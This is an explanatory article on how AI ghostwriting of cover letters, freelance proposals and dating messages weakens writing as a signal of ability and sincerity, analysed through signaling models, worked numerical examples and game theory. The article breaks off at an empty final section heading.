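# Competitive pressure to use AI ghostwriting in hiring, dating and other personal contests

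## Why writing counts in hiring and dating

AI ghostwriting is the use of an AI system to write or substantially rewrite a text that the user presents as their own. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, job seekers have used such systems for cover letters and résumés, and people on dating apps have used them for profiles, opening lines and replies. Both settings are contests, because an employer with one vacancy turns most applicants away and a person with a full inbox answers only a few messages. Critics argue that each person who uses AI ghostwriting pushes the others to do the same. They also make the independent claim that, because of AI ghostwriting, writing no longer shows who is able or sincere.

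Ruth and Dan are invented examples. Ruth, a web developer, is bidding on a freelance site for a small job repairing a shop's checkout page. She has read the advertisement twice and is writing ninety words about what has probably gone wrong. She suspects that most of the other bidders have pasted the advertisement into a chatbot and sent something smoother than hers in a fraction of the time. Dan has matched with a woman on a dating app and has been looking at the empty message box for ten minutes. He assumes that the other men writing to her are getting their jokes from a chatbot. Ruth and Dan would both rather write for themselves, but they wonder whether that would put them at a disadvantage. Neither knows what their rivals are doing, but a mistaken suspicion could push them towards using a chatbot as strongly as a correct one.

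### What the reader is trying to find out

Employers used to be able to judge from a cover letter how good a candidate was and how much they wanted this particular job, according to the economist Judd Kessler, writing in Knowledge at Wharton. Good writers with strong backgrounds found it easier to produce an impressive letter, and only someone keen on the job would spend hours tailoring a letter to it. How much a candidate wants the job matters to a firm that is unsure whether they will put in the work the role needs.

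Economists call such a letter a signal, an observable action from which the reader infers something hidden. A signal is informative when sending it is harder, or less worthwhile, for some people than for others. Michael Spence formalized this idea in 1973. A message that is about as easy and worthwhile for one sender as for another is cheap talk, and sending it proves nothing by itself. "I am very excited about this opportunity" is cheap talk. A paragraph showing that the applicant understood the fault in the checkout page was more informative, at least while a person had to write it.

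The effort put into an application can matter even when the text contains little information about the applicant's ability. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250 on Freelancer.com, a large site for one-off remote work. Their data include about 960,000 applications submitted between January 2021 and the release of ChatGPT, each with a written proposal. The proposals averaged 89 words. Where click records allowed a measurement, workers took an average of about a minute and a half between opening the advertisement and applying, which is too little time to demonstrate much programming skill.

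Employers nonetheless took the proposals into account. Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score each proposal on nine points. Five measured how well it was tailored to the advertisement, such as whether the worker had clearly read it and understood the goal of the task. The other four covered relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Employers would pay more for a worker whose proposal scored well on tailoring, but the extra amount they would pay for the other four points was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

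The likely reason is that tailoring showed effort, which the employer could not see directly. The same worker's proposals usually scored higher when they took longer to write. Among workers who got the job, those who had spent more time applying were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. When Galdin and Silbert controlled for that time, the link between a proposal's score and a five-star finish shrank by about 41%. So proposals helped employers judge workers in large part by showing how long the workers had spent applying.

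The recorded time included reading as well as writing, so a long time may indicate a conscientious worker, or only one who had understood the job before bidding on it. Both are good for the employer, but only conscientiousness is part of the worker's general ability. These were also small coding jobs for strangers. A hospital hiring a nurse can rely on licences and references, and may read a cover letter quite differently.

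The reader of a dating message makes the same sort of inference, but about different things. She wants to know whether the sender is funny, whether he has looked at her profile or sends everyone the same line, and whether he means what he writes. Wit is a skill, like programming, so a witty message signals competence. To show that he has paid attention and is writing in good faith, the sender needs to signal sincerity.

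An employer who doubts a programmer's competence can set a test, but interest is harder to check. Asking candidates again whether they want the job reveals little, because the same chatbot can write both answers. The employer has to look instead for things that take up the candidate's own time. Kessler's example is taking one of the firm's employees out for coffee, which uses an hour that the candidate can't spend on another application.

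Employers sometimes ask openly for sincerity. Oceans, an outsourcing company, asked candidates to record a video about their most controversial personal conviction about the workplace. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Employers to job seekers* (2026) reports that most of the more than 300 responses were so similar in content and structure that the hiring team attributed them to AI. Even some of the best-qualified candidates were hard to tell apart. An opinion borrowed from a chatbot doesn't help an employer learn what the candidate thinks, however well the candidate delivers it.

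Authorship does not always matter, though. Kessler points out that a former boss may let AI draft a letter of recommendation without spoiling it, because what counts is the boss's willingness to stand behind the contents. Dani Cohen, a 27-year-old business owner quoted in ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), would much rather receive an AI-written farewell after a few dates than hear nothing at all. Such a message still tells her what the sender has decided. But Clara Sullivan, a 22-year-old student in the same story, would not reply to a potential partner if she knew that AI had written his messages. During courtship, much of what the reader wants to learn is whether the sender made an effort.

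### From the first text to the meeting

Suppose the job Ruth wants is on Freelancer.com, where she submits a proposal and a price. The site's algorithm ranks applications mostly by reputation and past performance, and doesn't use the price or the text. Before ChatGPT, a job in Galdin and Silbert's data drew about 29 applications on average, and they estimate that the employer considered about 12 of them. Ruth's ninety words do little to get her into that group and matter mainly once she is in it.

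At that point the employer knows little about her beyond her price, her country, her record on the site and her proposal. More than 99.9% of the applications came from workers who had never worked for that employer before. Most of the workers (71%) had never won a job on the site at all, and for them the proposal was probably the best chance to stand out. If he likes what he reads, he can open a private conversation, which only he can start. A first positive reply, whether a message or an invitation to interview, is called a callback. If he then offers her the job, she has 46 hours to accept it, and afterwards he can judge her by her code. Of these steps, writing decides only the callback, but that is where most of the dozen applicants drop out. Employers also make this choice in a hurry. Galdin, interviewed for Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*,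 describes around 60 applications arriving within a few minutes.

In ordinary hiring, employers usually interview applicants before making an offer, and the interview can show that a cover letter was exaggerated. Fortune (2025) published an account of applicants who used AI to send thousands of applications a day and then came to interviews unsure what the company did. Interviewers discovered this, but only after using interview slots that keener candidates might have had.

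Dan's route is longer and has fewer checks. His photographs and short profile get him the match, his opening line determines whether he gets a reply, and the conversation determines whether he gets a date. Futurism retells two cases from the Guardian. Nina, 35, received the opener "your smile is effortlessly captivating", decided that no one talks like that, and did not answer. Rachel, 36, spent three weeks messaging a man on the app Hinge who seemed to want to know her on a deeper level. When they met at a bar, he was nothing like the sensitive, confident person in the messages, which he had written with ChatGPT's help.

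Rachel learned the truth at the first meeting, much as an interviewer would, but by then she had lost three weeks. Chatfishing is using AI to write one's side of a dating conversation without telling the other person. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on "Chatfishing" on Dating Apps and in Texting* (2025) predicts that it will make getting to know people by text less efficient in this way. Logan Ury, the director of relationship science at Hinge, urges caution for the same reason, saying in Vanderbilt University's *AI chatbots are helping people communicate with dating partners* (2026) that the person who turns up should be the person the match has been talking to.

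Unaided text can misrepresent its writer too. Marie Lansley, 36, told the Associated Press in the ABC News story that she finds it hard to start conversations on dating apps, though she is comfortable doing so in person. Her unaided openers would undersell her. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* explains more generally that people evolved to talk with gestures, faces and eye contact filling in what they leave unsaid, and a dating app removes those cues. A chatbot might help somebody like Lansley write messages that better reflect how she is in person. It did the opposite for Rachel's match, and someone reading a single message can't tell which has happened.

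### How much help

"Using AI" covers very different amounts of help. In correction, the software fixes spelling and grammar in text the person wrote. In polishing, it rewords what the person has already said. In full drafting, it composes the text from a prompt, an advertisement or a screenshot, and the person approves it, perhaps after some editing. In automated sending, the person may not see the individual text or even choose its recipient. AI ghostwriting, as defined above, excludes correction but includes polishing once the rewriting becomes substantial, though there is no exact threshold for that.

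Each degree of AI help hides something different from the reader. Correction hides how well the applicant spells, which matters for a copy editor but hardly at all for Ruth. Drafting hides how much effort the applicant made. Freelancer.com's own tool, introduced in April 2023, wrote a proposal from the advertisement and the worker's profile at the click of a button, so a tailored text no longer showed that the worker had read the advertisement. With automated sending, the reader can't even be sure that the applicant picked this job. Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, told Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so*, that a tool that applies to as many jobs as the user likes costs about $20, and that employers can no longer tell which applicants are seriously interested. The mechanism is clear, but Chait sells remedies for this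 problem, so his account of its size should be treated with some caution.

Scientific American describes three apps that use AI to write dating messages. Rizz and YourMove AI suggest replies to screenshots of incoming messages. Volar, which launched in late 2023 and closed in 2024, let users train an AI version of themselves to flirt with another user's AI before the two people met.

People who object to AI help tend to object to some uses and not others. Joseph Eitner, the head of human resources at a New York investment firm, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he doesn't mind candidates using AI to add keywords, clean up grammar or think through a question, but he wants them to do the writing and sending themselves. Ury takes nearly the same position, accepting AI feedback on a profile but not messages pasted from a chatbot. Mason Naung, a 25-year-old student in the ABC News story, can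 see the use of AI for an icebreaker but would consider it a "small red flag" if it continued after that. A survey that measures only whether people "use AI" counts all these uses together.

### Friends, résumé writers and Cyrano

People had help with their romantic messages and job applications long before chatbots. Dating coaches now cite Cyrano de Bergerac, the hero of a nineteenth-century play who supplies another man's romantic words. Single people have always asked friends how to answer a message, as The Next Web's *AI is writing your date's messages* acknowledges, and job seekers with money could hire a professional to write their résumé. Professional résumé writers now warn customers against AI résumés, according to Hale (2026), in *Even professional CV writers are warning not to use AI*. They may be right, but AI also competes with them at a lower price.

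The most obvious change is price. In 2024 a service called AI Apply charged from $38 a month and advertised itself as much cheaper than a career counselor, NBC Chicago reported. Its chief executive said it did what every career coach tells people to do and tailored the résumé to each job. That is a fair defence for any one customer, but it is a problem when the tailoring is supposed to show that this customer, unlike the others, cared enough to do it.

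AI also made help faster and easier to get. Kessler estimates that a thoughtful letter that once took hours now takes minutes. A chatbot can also help far more people than a clever friend with one free evening, including those who never had such a friend. The Conversation's *Five ways artificial intelligence can improve your dating life* makes this case for relationship advice, which some people get from friends or a therapist and others could not get at all before AI offered it at any hour. Access to human help was hardly fair, and part of what readers took for ability or charm was probably the result of having that help.

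It is less clear whether AI help is harder to notice than human help. Employers on Freelancer.com could not see which proposals came from the site's tool. But a woman in Virginia caught her Hinge match using AI because of the phrase "makes a playlist for every life moment energy", and he admitted to using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Employers told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they would struggle to spot a single automatically submitted application, but that the use of software became obvious once hundreds arrived with the same mistakes. Human helpers left no such pattern, because different people's friends make different mistakes. A reader with a large pile of letters may therefore know that AI wrote many of them but not which ones.

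### Use, pressure and lost information

Arguments about AI ghostwriting often treat as one three questions that need separate evidence. The simplest is how many people use it, and for what. In a survey by Match and the Kinsey Institute, 26% of US singles said they use AI to enhance their dating, but that figure doesn't show why they use it. Lansley uses chatbots because opening messages are hard to write, and she might do so even if no other woman in San Francisco did.

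Compelled adoption means using AI because rivals' use puts those who abstain at a disadvantage. It includes people like Ruth who would prefer that nobody used it. Showing that it happens requires evidence that people respond to what their competitors do, or at least to what they believe their competitors do. This motive can easily mix with others, as it does for Stephen Harris, a 37-year-old in San Antonio looking for work in technical support. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he will stop using AI on his résumé when recruiters stop using AI to evaluate it, which is pressure from employers. He also said that tailoring his résumé quickly helps him apply earlier than others, which is competition with other job seekers.

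It is also unclear whether avoiding AI hurts an applicant's chances. Sneha Sharma, in the same article, applied to up to 300 jobs over about six months with the help of AI and got no interviews. She then wrote her résumés from scratch and got seven interviews within two weeks. But she had also begun cold-calling and emailing recruiters, so it's unclear which change led to the interviews.

AI ghostwriting can make a text less informative to readers, whatever the writers' motives. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between a cover letter's tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after Freelancer.com introduced its AI writing tool. This is evidence about how employers treated the letters, but it doesn't show whether workers used the tool because they felt pressure from other workers or because they were glad to save time. It also doesn't show how much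 worse employers' hiring choices became, since employers began to give more weight to work histories.

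## When cheap writing stops telling people apart

Long before chatbots, economists had an explanation for why a tailored letter would lose its value once anyone could produce one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) starts with an employer who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be and may not find out until long after hiring them. Hiring is therefore a gamble, and the employer offers each applicant a wage based on the average productivity of past hires who looked the same on paper.

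Some of what the employer sees is fixed, such as the applicant's age or past criminal record. Applicants can change other things, which Spence called signals, at a cost. His main example was education, and he counted time and unpleasantness as costs along with money. Applicants acquire a signal when the extra pay exceeds what it costs them, so it can stay informative only if its cost is higher for less productive people. Whether that holds depends on the job. Good copywriters probably find it easier to write a fluent letter than bad ones do, but there is no obvious reason why the same should be true of welders.

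Employers see how their hires turn out and revise what they will pay for a given signal, and the next applicants respond to the new pay. The market is in equilibrium when employers' experience after hiring keeps confirming what they believed before. Employers can tell able applicants from weaker ones in a separating outcome, where the two groups send different signals, but not in a pooling outcome, where both send the same one.

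Spence meant his theory for people who enter the market too rarely to earn a reputation for honest signaling. That describes most job seekers, including the many newcomers on Freelancer.com. A freelancer with two hundred good ratings depends less on signaling.

### A worked example

Suppose that half the applicants for a job are worth 100 to the employer and the other half are worth 50. The employer pays each applicant its best estimate of their worth. Writing a good letter takes effort equivalent to 10 in pay for an able applicant and 60 for a weaker one, because the weaker applicant has to find out things the able one already knows.

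In a separating outcome, the employer pays 100 to anyone who sends a good letter and 50 to anyone who doesn't. An able applicant nets 90 by writing one, more than the 50 for not writing. A weaker applicant would net only 40 by writing one, so they take the 50 instead. The letter writers turn out to be worth 100 to the employer and the others 50, so he has no reason to change what he pays.

If everyone has a chatbot, the cost of the same letter falls to 2. At the old rates a weaker applicant would net 98 by sending one, so everyone sends one. For a while the employer pays 100 to applicants worth 75 on average. Then he notices and cuts the pay to 75, which leaves every applicant with 73. This is a pooling outcome. If he still assumes that anyone without a letter is weak and pays them 50, applicants will keep sending letters even though he learns nothing from them.

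Able applicants have each lost 17, and weaker ones have each gained 23. The employer is no better or worse off, since he still pays an average of 75 per applicant. On average, applicants have gained 3, because letters now cost them 2 each, down from an average of 5 (10 for half of them and nothing for the rest).

Spence also described this pooling outcome and noted that it can arise even when the signal costs everyone the same. People keep paying for a useless signal as long as it costs less than the pay they would lose without it, which is 25 in the example. Another stable outcome is for the employer to ignore letters and pay everyone 75, which would save each applicant the remaining cost of 2. Which outcome a market reaches depends on what employers infer from a missing letter.

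The letter in the example separates the two groups only if it costs weaker applicants more than the 50 they could gain by passing for able, and costs able applicants less than 50. It therefore didn't fail simply because its cost fell. If a chatbot had saved both groups 5, cutting the costs to 5 and 55, the letters would have stayed as informative as before and able applicants would have been better off. But the letter can fail even when it still costs weaker applicants more. If it cost able applicants 2 and weaker applicants 20, everyone would send one, because both costs are below 50.

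### The value of the saved effort

In the example, applicants as a group gain when the employer loses information. That information affects only who gets the money, because each person produces the same amount whatever the employer knows about them.

In Spence's numerical example, even able workers can be worse off with signaling than without it. Half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2, and each unit of education costs the weaker group 1 and the able group 0.5. Able workers need more than one unit to keep the others from copying them, so they spend more than 0.5 of their wage of 2 and keep less than 1.5. If nobody bought education, everyone would earn 1.5, but an able worker who alone skipped it would earn only 1. Able workers can gain from signaling if they are a small enough minority, because the average wage without it would be low. They can also gain if the signal is much easier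 for them to produce than for others, as cover letters were before chatbots.

Spence accepted the objection that signals also help put the right people in the right jobs. To include this in the worked example, suppose an employer who recognizes an able applicant gives them harder work, which produces extra output. The chatbot saves 3 per applicant, or 6 for every able applicant. If recognizing an able applicant adds more than 6 to output, the loss of information outweighs the saved effort.

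Galdin and Silbert estimated this balance for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They fitted a model based on Spence's to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with uninformative proposals that took no effort to write. Workers' total benefit from the market fell by 4%. The fall would have been larger, but workers saved the effort of writing, and the less able workers whom employers now hired tended to have lower costs of doing the job. Employers gained less than 1%, since lower wages roughly made up for weaker hires. Overall, the market produced 1% less benefit.

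So in that simulation the lost information was worth a little more than the saved effort. The result may not carry over to other kinds of hiring. A proposal of about 90 words takes little effort to write, and a bad choice for a $200 job does limited damage. Applications for permanent jobs may be much longer, so there is more effort to save, but employers also have much more to lose from hiring the wrong person.

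### When AI makes writing more informative

The chatbot in the worked example gives everyone the same letter for the same cost. Real chatbots help some people more than others. Someone who knows the subject may give better instructions and notice more of the mistakes, while someone who knows little has more room to improve. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, built a model around these differences. A person writes a pitch, such as a cover letter or a business plan, and its quality is the sum of four things:

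signal = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The boost is zero when AI is unavailable and otherwise varies from writer to writer. The reader knows whether AI was available but not how much it helped this writer. She estimates the writer's expertise from the pitch, and the writer's pay depends on her estimate.

Effort matters less here than in Spence's model. An extra hour improves everyone's pitch equally, so in equilibrium everyone makes the same effort, and the reader can work out how much that is and subtract it. She learns from the expertise that shows in the text. She can subtract the average AI boost in the same way, so if AI improved every pitch by the same amount, she would lose no information. In the worked example she did lose information, because letters were either good or not and the chatbot brought them all up to the same level.

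The reader can't see how the boost differs between writers. If the differences are unrelated to expertise, they only add noise. If novices get larger boosts, their pitches also move closer to those of experts. If experts get larger boosts, the pitches move further apart, which can more than make up for the noise. The covariance of expertise and boost measures how the two are related. It is positive when people with above-average expertise tend to get above-average boosts, and negative when they tend to get below-average ones.

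Cowgill and colleagues proved that AI makes the reader more accurate on average if and only if this covariance lies outside an interval that runs from a negative number to a positive one. Inside the interval, AI makes her less accurate. They measure inaccuracy by the average squared difference between the reader's estimate and the writer's true expertise. This equals (1 − ρ²)V, where V is the variance of expertise and ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. With C for the covariance, B for the variance of the boost and N for the variance of the noise, the squared correlation when AI is available is

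ρ² = (V + C)² / [V(V + 2C + B + N)]

Without AI it is V / (V + N), and AI improves accuracy when the first expression is larger than the second. As an illustration, Cowgill and colleagues set V and N to 1 and B to 2. The formula then gives these errors:

| Covariance of expertise and AI boost | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 0.50 |
| −1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
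| +0.62 | 0.50 |
| +1.00 | 0.33 |

At a covariance of −1, the pitch gives the reader no information about expertise, and the reader might as well assume that every writer is average. The upper end of the interval is about +0.62, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 between expertise and boost. Experts therefore have to benefit from AI considerably more than novices do before the reader is better off.

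If AI helped novices so much that the worst writers produced the best pitches, a reader who knew this could do well by reversing the ranking. This would require a covariance below the negative end of the interval, −1.62, but with the variances above, the covariance can't be lower than −1.41. The reversal becomes possible if the boost varies more, but Cowgill and colleagues think it unlikely in practice.

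The evidence is mixed on whether AI helps weaker or stronger performers more. Kian Abbas Nejad and colleagues reported in *Labor market signals* (2026) that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* describes an informal test with the opposite result. Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos, and a trained artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E, and 3,000 people rated them without knowing who had made them. Both improved with DALL·E, but the artist, who could ask for specific techniques and refer to art history, gained more. In their own experiments with ChatGPT in 2023, Cowgill and colleagues estimated that the covariance between ability and the gain from AI was slightly negative overall but positive for writers from non-English-speaking countries.

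In this model, AI can make pitches less informative even as they grow more varied. With a covariance of zero in the example above, the variance of pitch quality doubles from 2 to 4, and the reader's error rises from 0.50 to 0.75. An employer who still sees a wide range of good and bad letters therefore can't conclude that they are as informative as they used to be. Pitches become more alike, as people often complain, only if the covariance is below minus half the variance of the boost, which means novices gain a good deal more than experts.

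The model also assumes that the employer values expertise but not skill with AI. That is reasonable if the job requires answering clients' questions in person. But if the new employee will have the same chatbot at work, the employer may be paying partly for what the employee can do with it.

### When able applicants have to write more

If good letters no longer distinguish applicants, an employer can demand better ones. Suppose the good letter in the worked example made ten specific points about the job, each of which cost an able applicant 1 and a weaker applicant 6. A chatbot cuts the cost of a point to 0.5 for able applicants and 1 for weaker ones. Weaker applicants can now match the old letter at a cost of 10, which is less than the 50 they would gain by earning 100. But a letter with 51 points would cost them 51, more than they would gain. Only able applicants would send it, at a cost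 of 25.50.

The employer would again know exactly who was able. But able applicants would net 74.50, down from the original 90, even though each point costs them half as much as before. Weaker applicants would still get 50. The average applicant would be worse off than before the chatbot, and worse off than in the pooling outcome where everyone netted 73.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models this possibility with applicants of either high or low ability. They can demonstrate their ability through a piece of writing and through evidence that AI can't easily supply, such as a supervised work trial. The employer can't see who used AI. Weaker applicants save more effort by using it, so able applicants may have to produce more writing to keep weaker ones from imitating them. The extra writing can take more effort than AI saves, which leaves society worse off even though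 the employer judges everyone correctly. According to Vaccari, Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) use a model in which workers develop skills over time to show that easier production with AI can also raise the performance people need to stand out. Jungbauer (2026) shows how applications can improve while the allocation of talent gets worse.

In Vaccari's model, letters can also stop revealing ability, depending partly on how the AI company sets its membership fee and its price per unit of use. If the fee is substantial but use is cheap, a weaker applicant, who finds writing harder, will buy membership even for a fairly modest letter, while an able applicant still writes hers by hand. The weaker applicant can then improve their letter more easily than she can improve hers, so a slightly better letter wouldn't set her apart. She would need a far better one, and if standing out isn't worth that much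 to her, she sends the same modest letter as everyone else.

In that pooling outcome, able applicants use no paid AI, but their letters no longer distinguish them from weaker applicants. When a single AI company sets its prices so that letters do reveal ability, only the able applicants buy its product. The number of people using AI is therefore a poor guide to how much information readers have lost. There is also an outcome in between, in which some weaker applicants send the same letter as the able ones and the rest send a basic letter that reveals their lower ability.

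Competition between AI companies can make letters informative again. If two or more companies already have the same tool, the model has an equilibrium in which they charge only the cost of the computing, with no membership fee. Able applicants can then write by hand without falling behind, and readers can judge ability from the letters. But low prices also make imitation cheap. Vaccari shows that applicants use more effort and computing in total under competition than under a monopolist whose prices also leave ability visible. A second company may also never enter the market, because it would expect price competition to keep it from recovering its development costs.

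AI companies can profit from making their tools more useful to people who don't buy them. If weaker applicants can imitate able ones more easily, able applicants need better letters to stand out, so they buy more AI. In one numerical example, a company improved its tool for both groups. Able applicants then needed letters about 17% better, and the total effort and computing used for signaling rose by about 3%, not counting what went into improving the tool. The employer learned no more than before. The total was still lower than if applicants had written everything by hand.

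Work trials are the obvious remedy, and long enough trials make letters unnecessary, but shorter ones can make it harder to tell applicants apart. Able applicants in the model use trials before they put extra work into letters. In one example where 95% of applicants are able, Vaccari compares a market with no trials to one where employers must offer trials 90% as long as it would take to separate applicants without letters. The trials reduce able applicants' need for AI, so the AI company changes its prices and product to serve weaker applicants. Both groups then send the same letter and complete the same trial, so the employer can't tell them apart, even though letters alone revealed everyone's ability in the market without trials.

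These results show what can happen under the model's assumptions, but Vaccari does not estimate how often it does. When several outcomes are possible, the results also depend on a rule that selects among them in the applicants' favor. The membership fee may matter less in practice, because many job seekers already have a chatbot for other purposes. Without a fee, the model predicts that letters will reveal ability and able applicants will write more.

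That prediction holds only if letters can still be improved. Nobody hiring for a small coding job would read 51 points, and a chatbot may already write a ninety-word proposal about as well as possible. Spence made a similar point about signals that come in only a few sizes, where the small one is too easy to copy and the next is too burdensome to be worthwhile. Short texts such as freelance proposals are therefore more likely to become uninformative, while longer ones are more likely to become more demanding. The weaker link between tailoring and callbacks on Freelancer.com is consistent with this.

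### Signaling interest

These models are mainly about ability, but a tailored letter or dating message is often meant to show interest, and Spence's condition can be adapted to this. Another man would find ten minutes of writing about as hard as Dan does, but Dan is writing to one woman, and a man writing to fifty would have to spend ten minutes on each. She could once take a message that clearly responded to her profile as a sign that the sender had not written fifty others like it. Once a chatbot can read a profile and write the opening line, a man with fifty matches can send equally personal messages to all of them.

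The consequences may be worse for Dan than for the able applicants in the worked example. When the employer could no longer tell people apart, he offered everyone an average wage, and the able applicants still netted 73. A woman reading her messages can only decide whether to reply. If she thinks too few senders are sincere, she may reply to none of them, which would leave Dan with nothing even if he was sincere.

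Cowgill and colleagues note that their model ranks people from worse to better and leaves out compatibility, where different readers want different things. A sender has less reason to fake a sense of humor if he wants a partner who shares his own. But he may still fake one if he only wants a reply, and a chatbot makes it easier to imitate the kind of humor the other person's profile suggests.

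## When other people's use makes abstaining costly

Whether Ruth should use a chatbot depends on how the employer interprets letters, which depends on what he expects applicants to send. Suppose the applicants in the worked example, half of them worth 100 and half worth 50, choose between a letter polished with AI, which costs every applicant 2, and a plain one, which costs nothing.

If the employer expects everyone to polish and reads a plain letter as weak, everyone polishes and nets 73, which is the pooling outcome. Since nobody sends a plain letter, he never finds out whether he was right about plain letters. If he expects nobody to polish, nobody does and everyone keeps the full 75, unless he would pay more than 77 for a polished letter.

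When all applicants polish their letters, the letters are uninformative, but each applicant still has to polish because refusing means losing 23. Each is only 2 worse off than if nobody polished, however, so strong pressure on individuals doesn't prove great harm to applicants as a group.

Very little suspicion is enough to create this pressure. An employer with no view about plain letters would see a 50% chance that one came from an able applicant. If he puts that chance below 46%, he pays less than 73, and polishing is worthwhile.

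Vaccari uses a standard rule from game theory to determine how the employer interprets a letter he didn't expect anyone to send. The employer attributes it to whichever ability group would more readily gain by sending it. Suppose polishing costs able applicants 2 but weaker ones 6, because they take longer to check what the chatbot wrote. When everyone polishes, a weaker applicant would switch to a plain letter for any pay above 69, and an able one only for pay above 73. The employer therefore attributes a plain letter to a weaker applicant, and everyone keeps polishing. By the same reasoning, if nobody polished, he would attribute the first polished letter to an able applicant and pay 100 for it, and soon everyone would send one.

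Now suppose able applicants are more reluctant to polish, perhaps because they take pride in their writing, so polishing lowers their payoff by 6 and weaker applicants' payoff by 2. Then a plain letter suggests ability, and the rule keeps only the outcome without polishing. If polishing lowers both payoffs equally, the rule doesn't favor either outcome. Few employers reason this carefully, but their view of plain letters probably depends on who they think is reluctant to use AI.

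### Who adopts first

Applicants don't all adopt AI at once. The table shows what happens if able applicants adopt it first and the employer knows the average worth of each group of letter writers.

| Who polishes | Worth of a polished letter | Worth of a plain letter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first few able applicants | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Half the able applicants | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| All the able applicants | 100 | 50 | 50 |
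| All the able and half the weaker | 83 | 50 | 33 |
| Everyone | 75 | 50 (if still read as weak) | 25 |

As able applicants leave the plain group, the people still in it look worse, so abstaining hurts them more. The benefit of using AI shrinks when weaker applicants join the polished group and make a polished letter less valuable. In this sequence, the pressure is greatest when every able applicant uses AI and no weaker one does. It then falls by half, but the remaining difference of 25 is still far more than the cost of 2.

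The pressure to polish depends on who adopts first. If equal shares of stronger and weaker applicants polish their letters, plain and polished letters are both worth 75, and nobody has a reason to spend 2 on polishing. If weaker applicants adopt first, readers will take a polished letter as a sign of a weak applicant. So a survey showing that most applicants use AI can't establish that the rest are under pressure to use it. They are under pressure only if readers think better of the people who use AI or prefer the text it produces.

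Adoption could also stop partway, because weaker applicants stop joining when polishing costs them as much as it adds to their pay. For exactly half of them to join, as in the fourth row, polishing would have to cost them about 33, and able applicants less. A chatbot subscription and a few minutes of editing would hardly cost that much, but the risk of being caught might.

### The risk of being found out

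Using AI is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the cost plus the expected penalty, which is the chance of exposure times the resulting loss. Suppose the employer rejects any application in which he detects AI, and a rejected applicant gets nothing. When only able applicants polish their applications, a weaker applicant choosing between 100 and 50 would accept a risk of detection of up to 48%. Once everyone polishes, the choice is between 75 and 50, and the most anyone would accept is about 31%. The same detection rate can therefore deter later users without deterring early ones.

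Exposure preserves more information about applicants if it falls mainly on the weaker ones. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models researchers who choose between deep work and shallower work with AI. Applicants with high potential produce many papers either way. Those with medium potential produce many only if they use AI, so a recruiter who counts papers pushes them to use it. The recruiter also sees the result of a test that applicants with real understanding always pass and others sometimes fail.

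Suppose equal numbers of deep workers with high potential and AI users with medium potential take the test, and it catches 80% of those who lack understanding. For every ten deep workers who pass, two AI users pass by luck. An applicant with many papers who passes is then about 83% likely to have high potential, compared with 50% without the test. An interview can do the same for a cover letter if the interviewer asks about something the applicant had to understand to write it.

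### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe this sort of pressure as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) described the version in which many people face the same choice. Each person has an option that is best for them whatever the others do, but each is better off the more the others refrain from it. If enough people refrain, they do better than they would if everyone took it.

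The letters in the worked example don't meet the first condition, because polishing is best only when the employer expects it, and otherwise it is best to write plainly. This is more like a convention about what to wear to an interview, which depends on what the interviewer is used to.

A slightly different contest does meet Schelling's conditions. Suppose ten equally good applicants want one job, which is worth 100 to each of them. The employer picks at random among the polished letters, or among all ten if none is polished. If nobody polishes, each applicant has a one-in-ten chance, worth 10. If everyone polishes, the chance is the same but each has spent 2, which leaves 8. An applicant who polishes when nobody else does gets the job and nets 98, while one who abstains when everyone else polishes gets nothing. Each applicant therefore does best by polishing, whatever the others do. Even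 if nine agreed to abstain, they would lose the job to the tenth, who would still polish.

The employer in this contest prefers polished text and doesn't consider what it reveals about the writer. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) reaches a similar result for academic admissions, which it models as a tournament. It finds that the arms race is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which nobody gains by changing their own behavior alone. This conclusion is stronger than the worked example supports, and it applies better to readers who rank applicants by their output than to readers who ask how applicants produced it.

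Even in the tournament, the pressure has a limit. If more than fifty applicants have an equal chance of getting a job worth 100, each applicant's chance is worth less than 2, which is what polishing costs. Some would then stop polishing and accept that they had no chance. Very crowded contests can therefore lead people to give up as well as push them towards AI.

Hockey players in 1969 seem to have faced a mixture of the two situations. Schelling quotes a Newsweek report in which one player said he went without a helmet "because the other guys don't" but thought everyone would wear one without complaint if the league required it. That sounds like a convention, but many players also believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and anyone who believed that would be tempted to take his off even if everyone else kept theirs on.

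The remedy depends on the applicants' situation. If polishing is a convention, an employer may be able to end it by convincing applicants that he doesn't hold plain writing against them. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would keep polishing even after agreeing to stop, so someone would have to enforce the agreement. Schelling points out that enforcement usually depends on whether anyone can observe individual choices or only the total. An employer who knows that a chatbot wrote many of the letters he receives, but not which ones, can observe only the total.

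In both situations, people's choices are a poor guide to what they want. A column on Schelling's helmets in the Taipei Times (2005) makes this point against the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people value from what they choose. Ruth's use of a chatbot would show that she preferred it to falling behind, but she might still vote for a rule that stopped everyone from using one.

### Suits, shirts and volume

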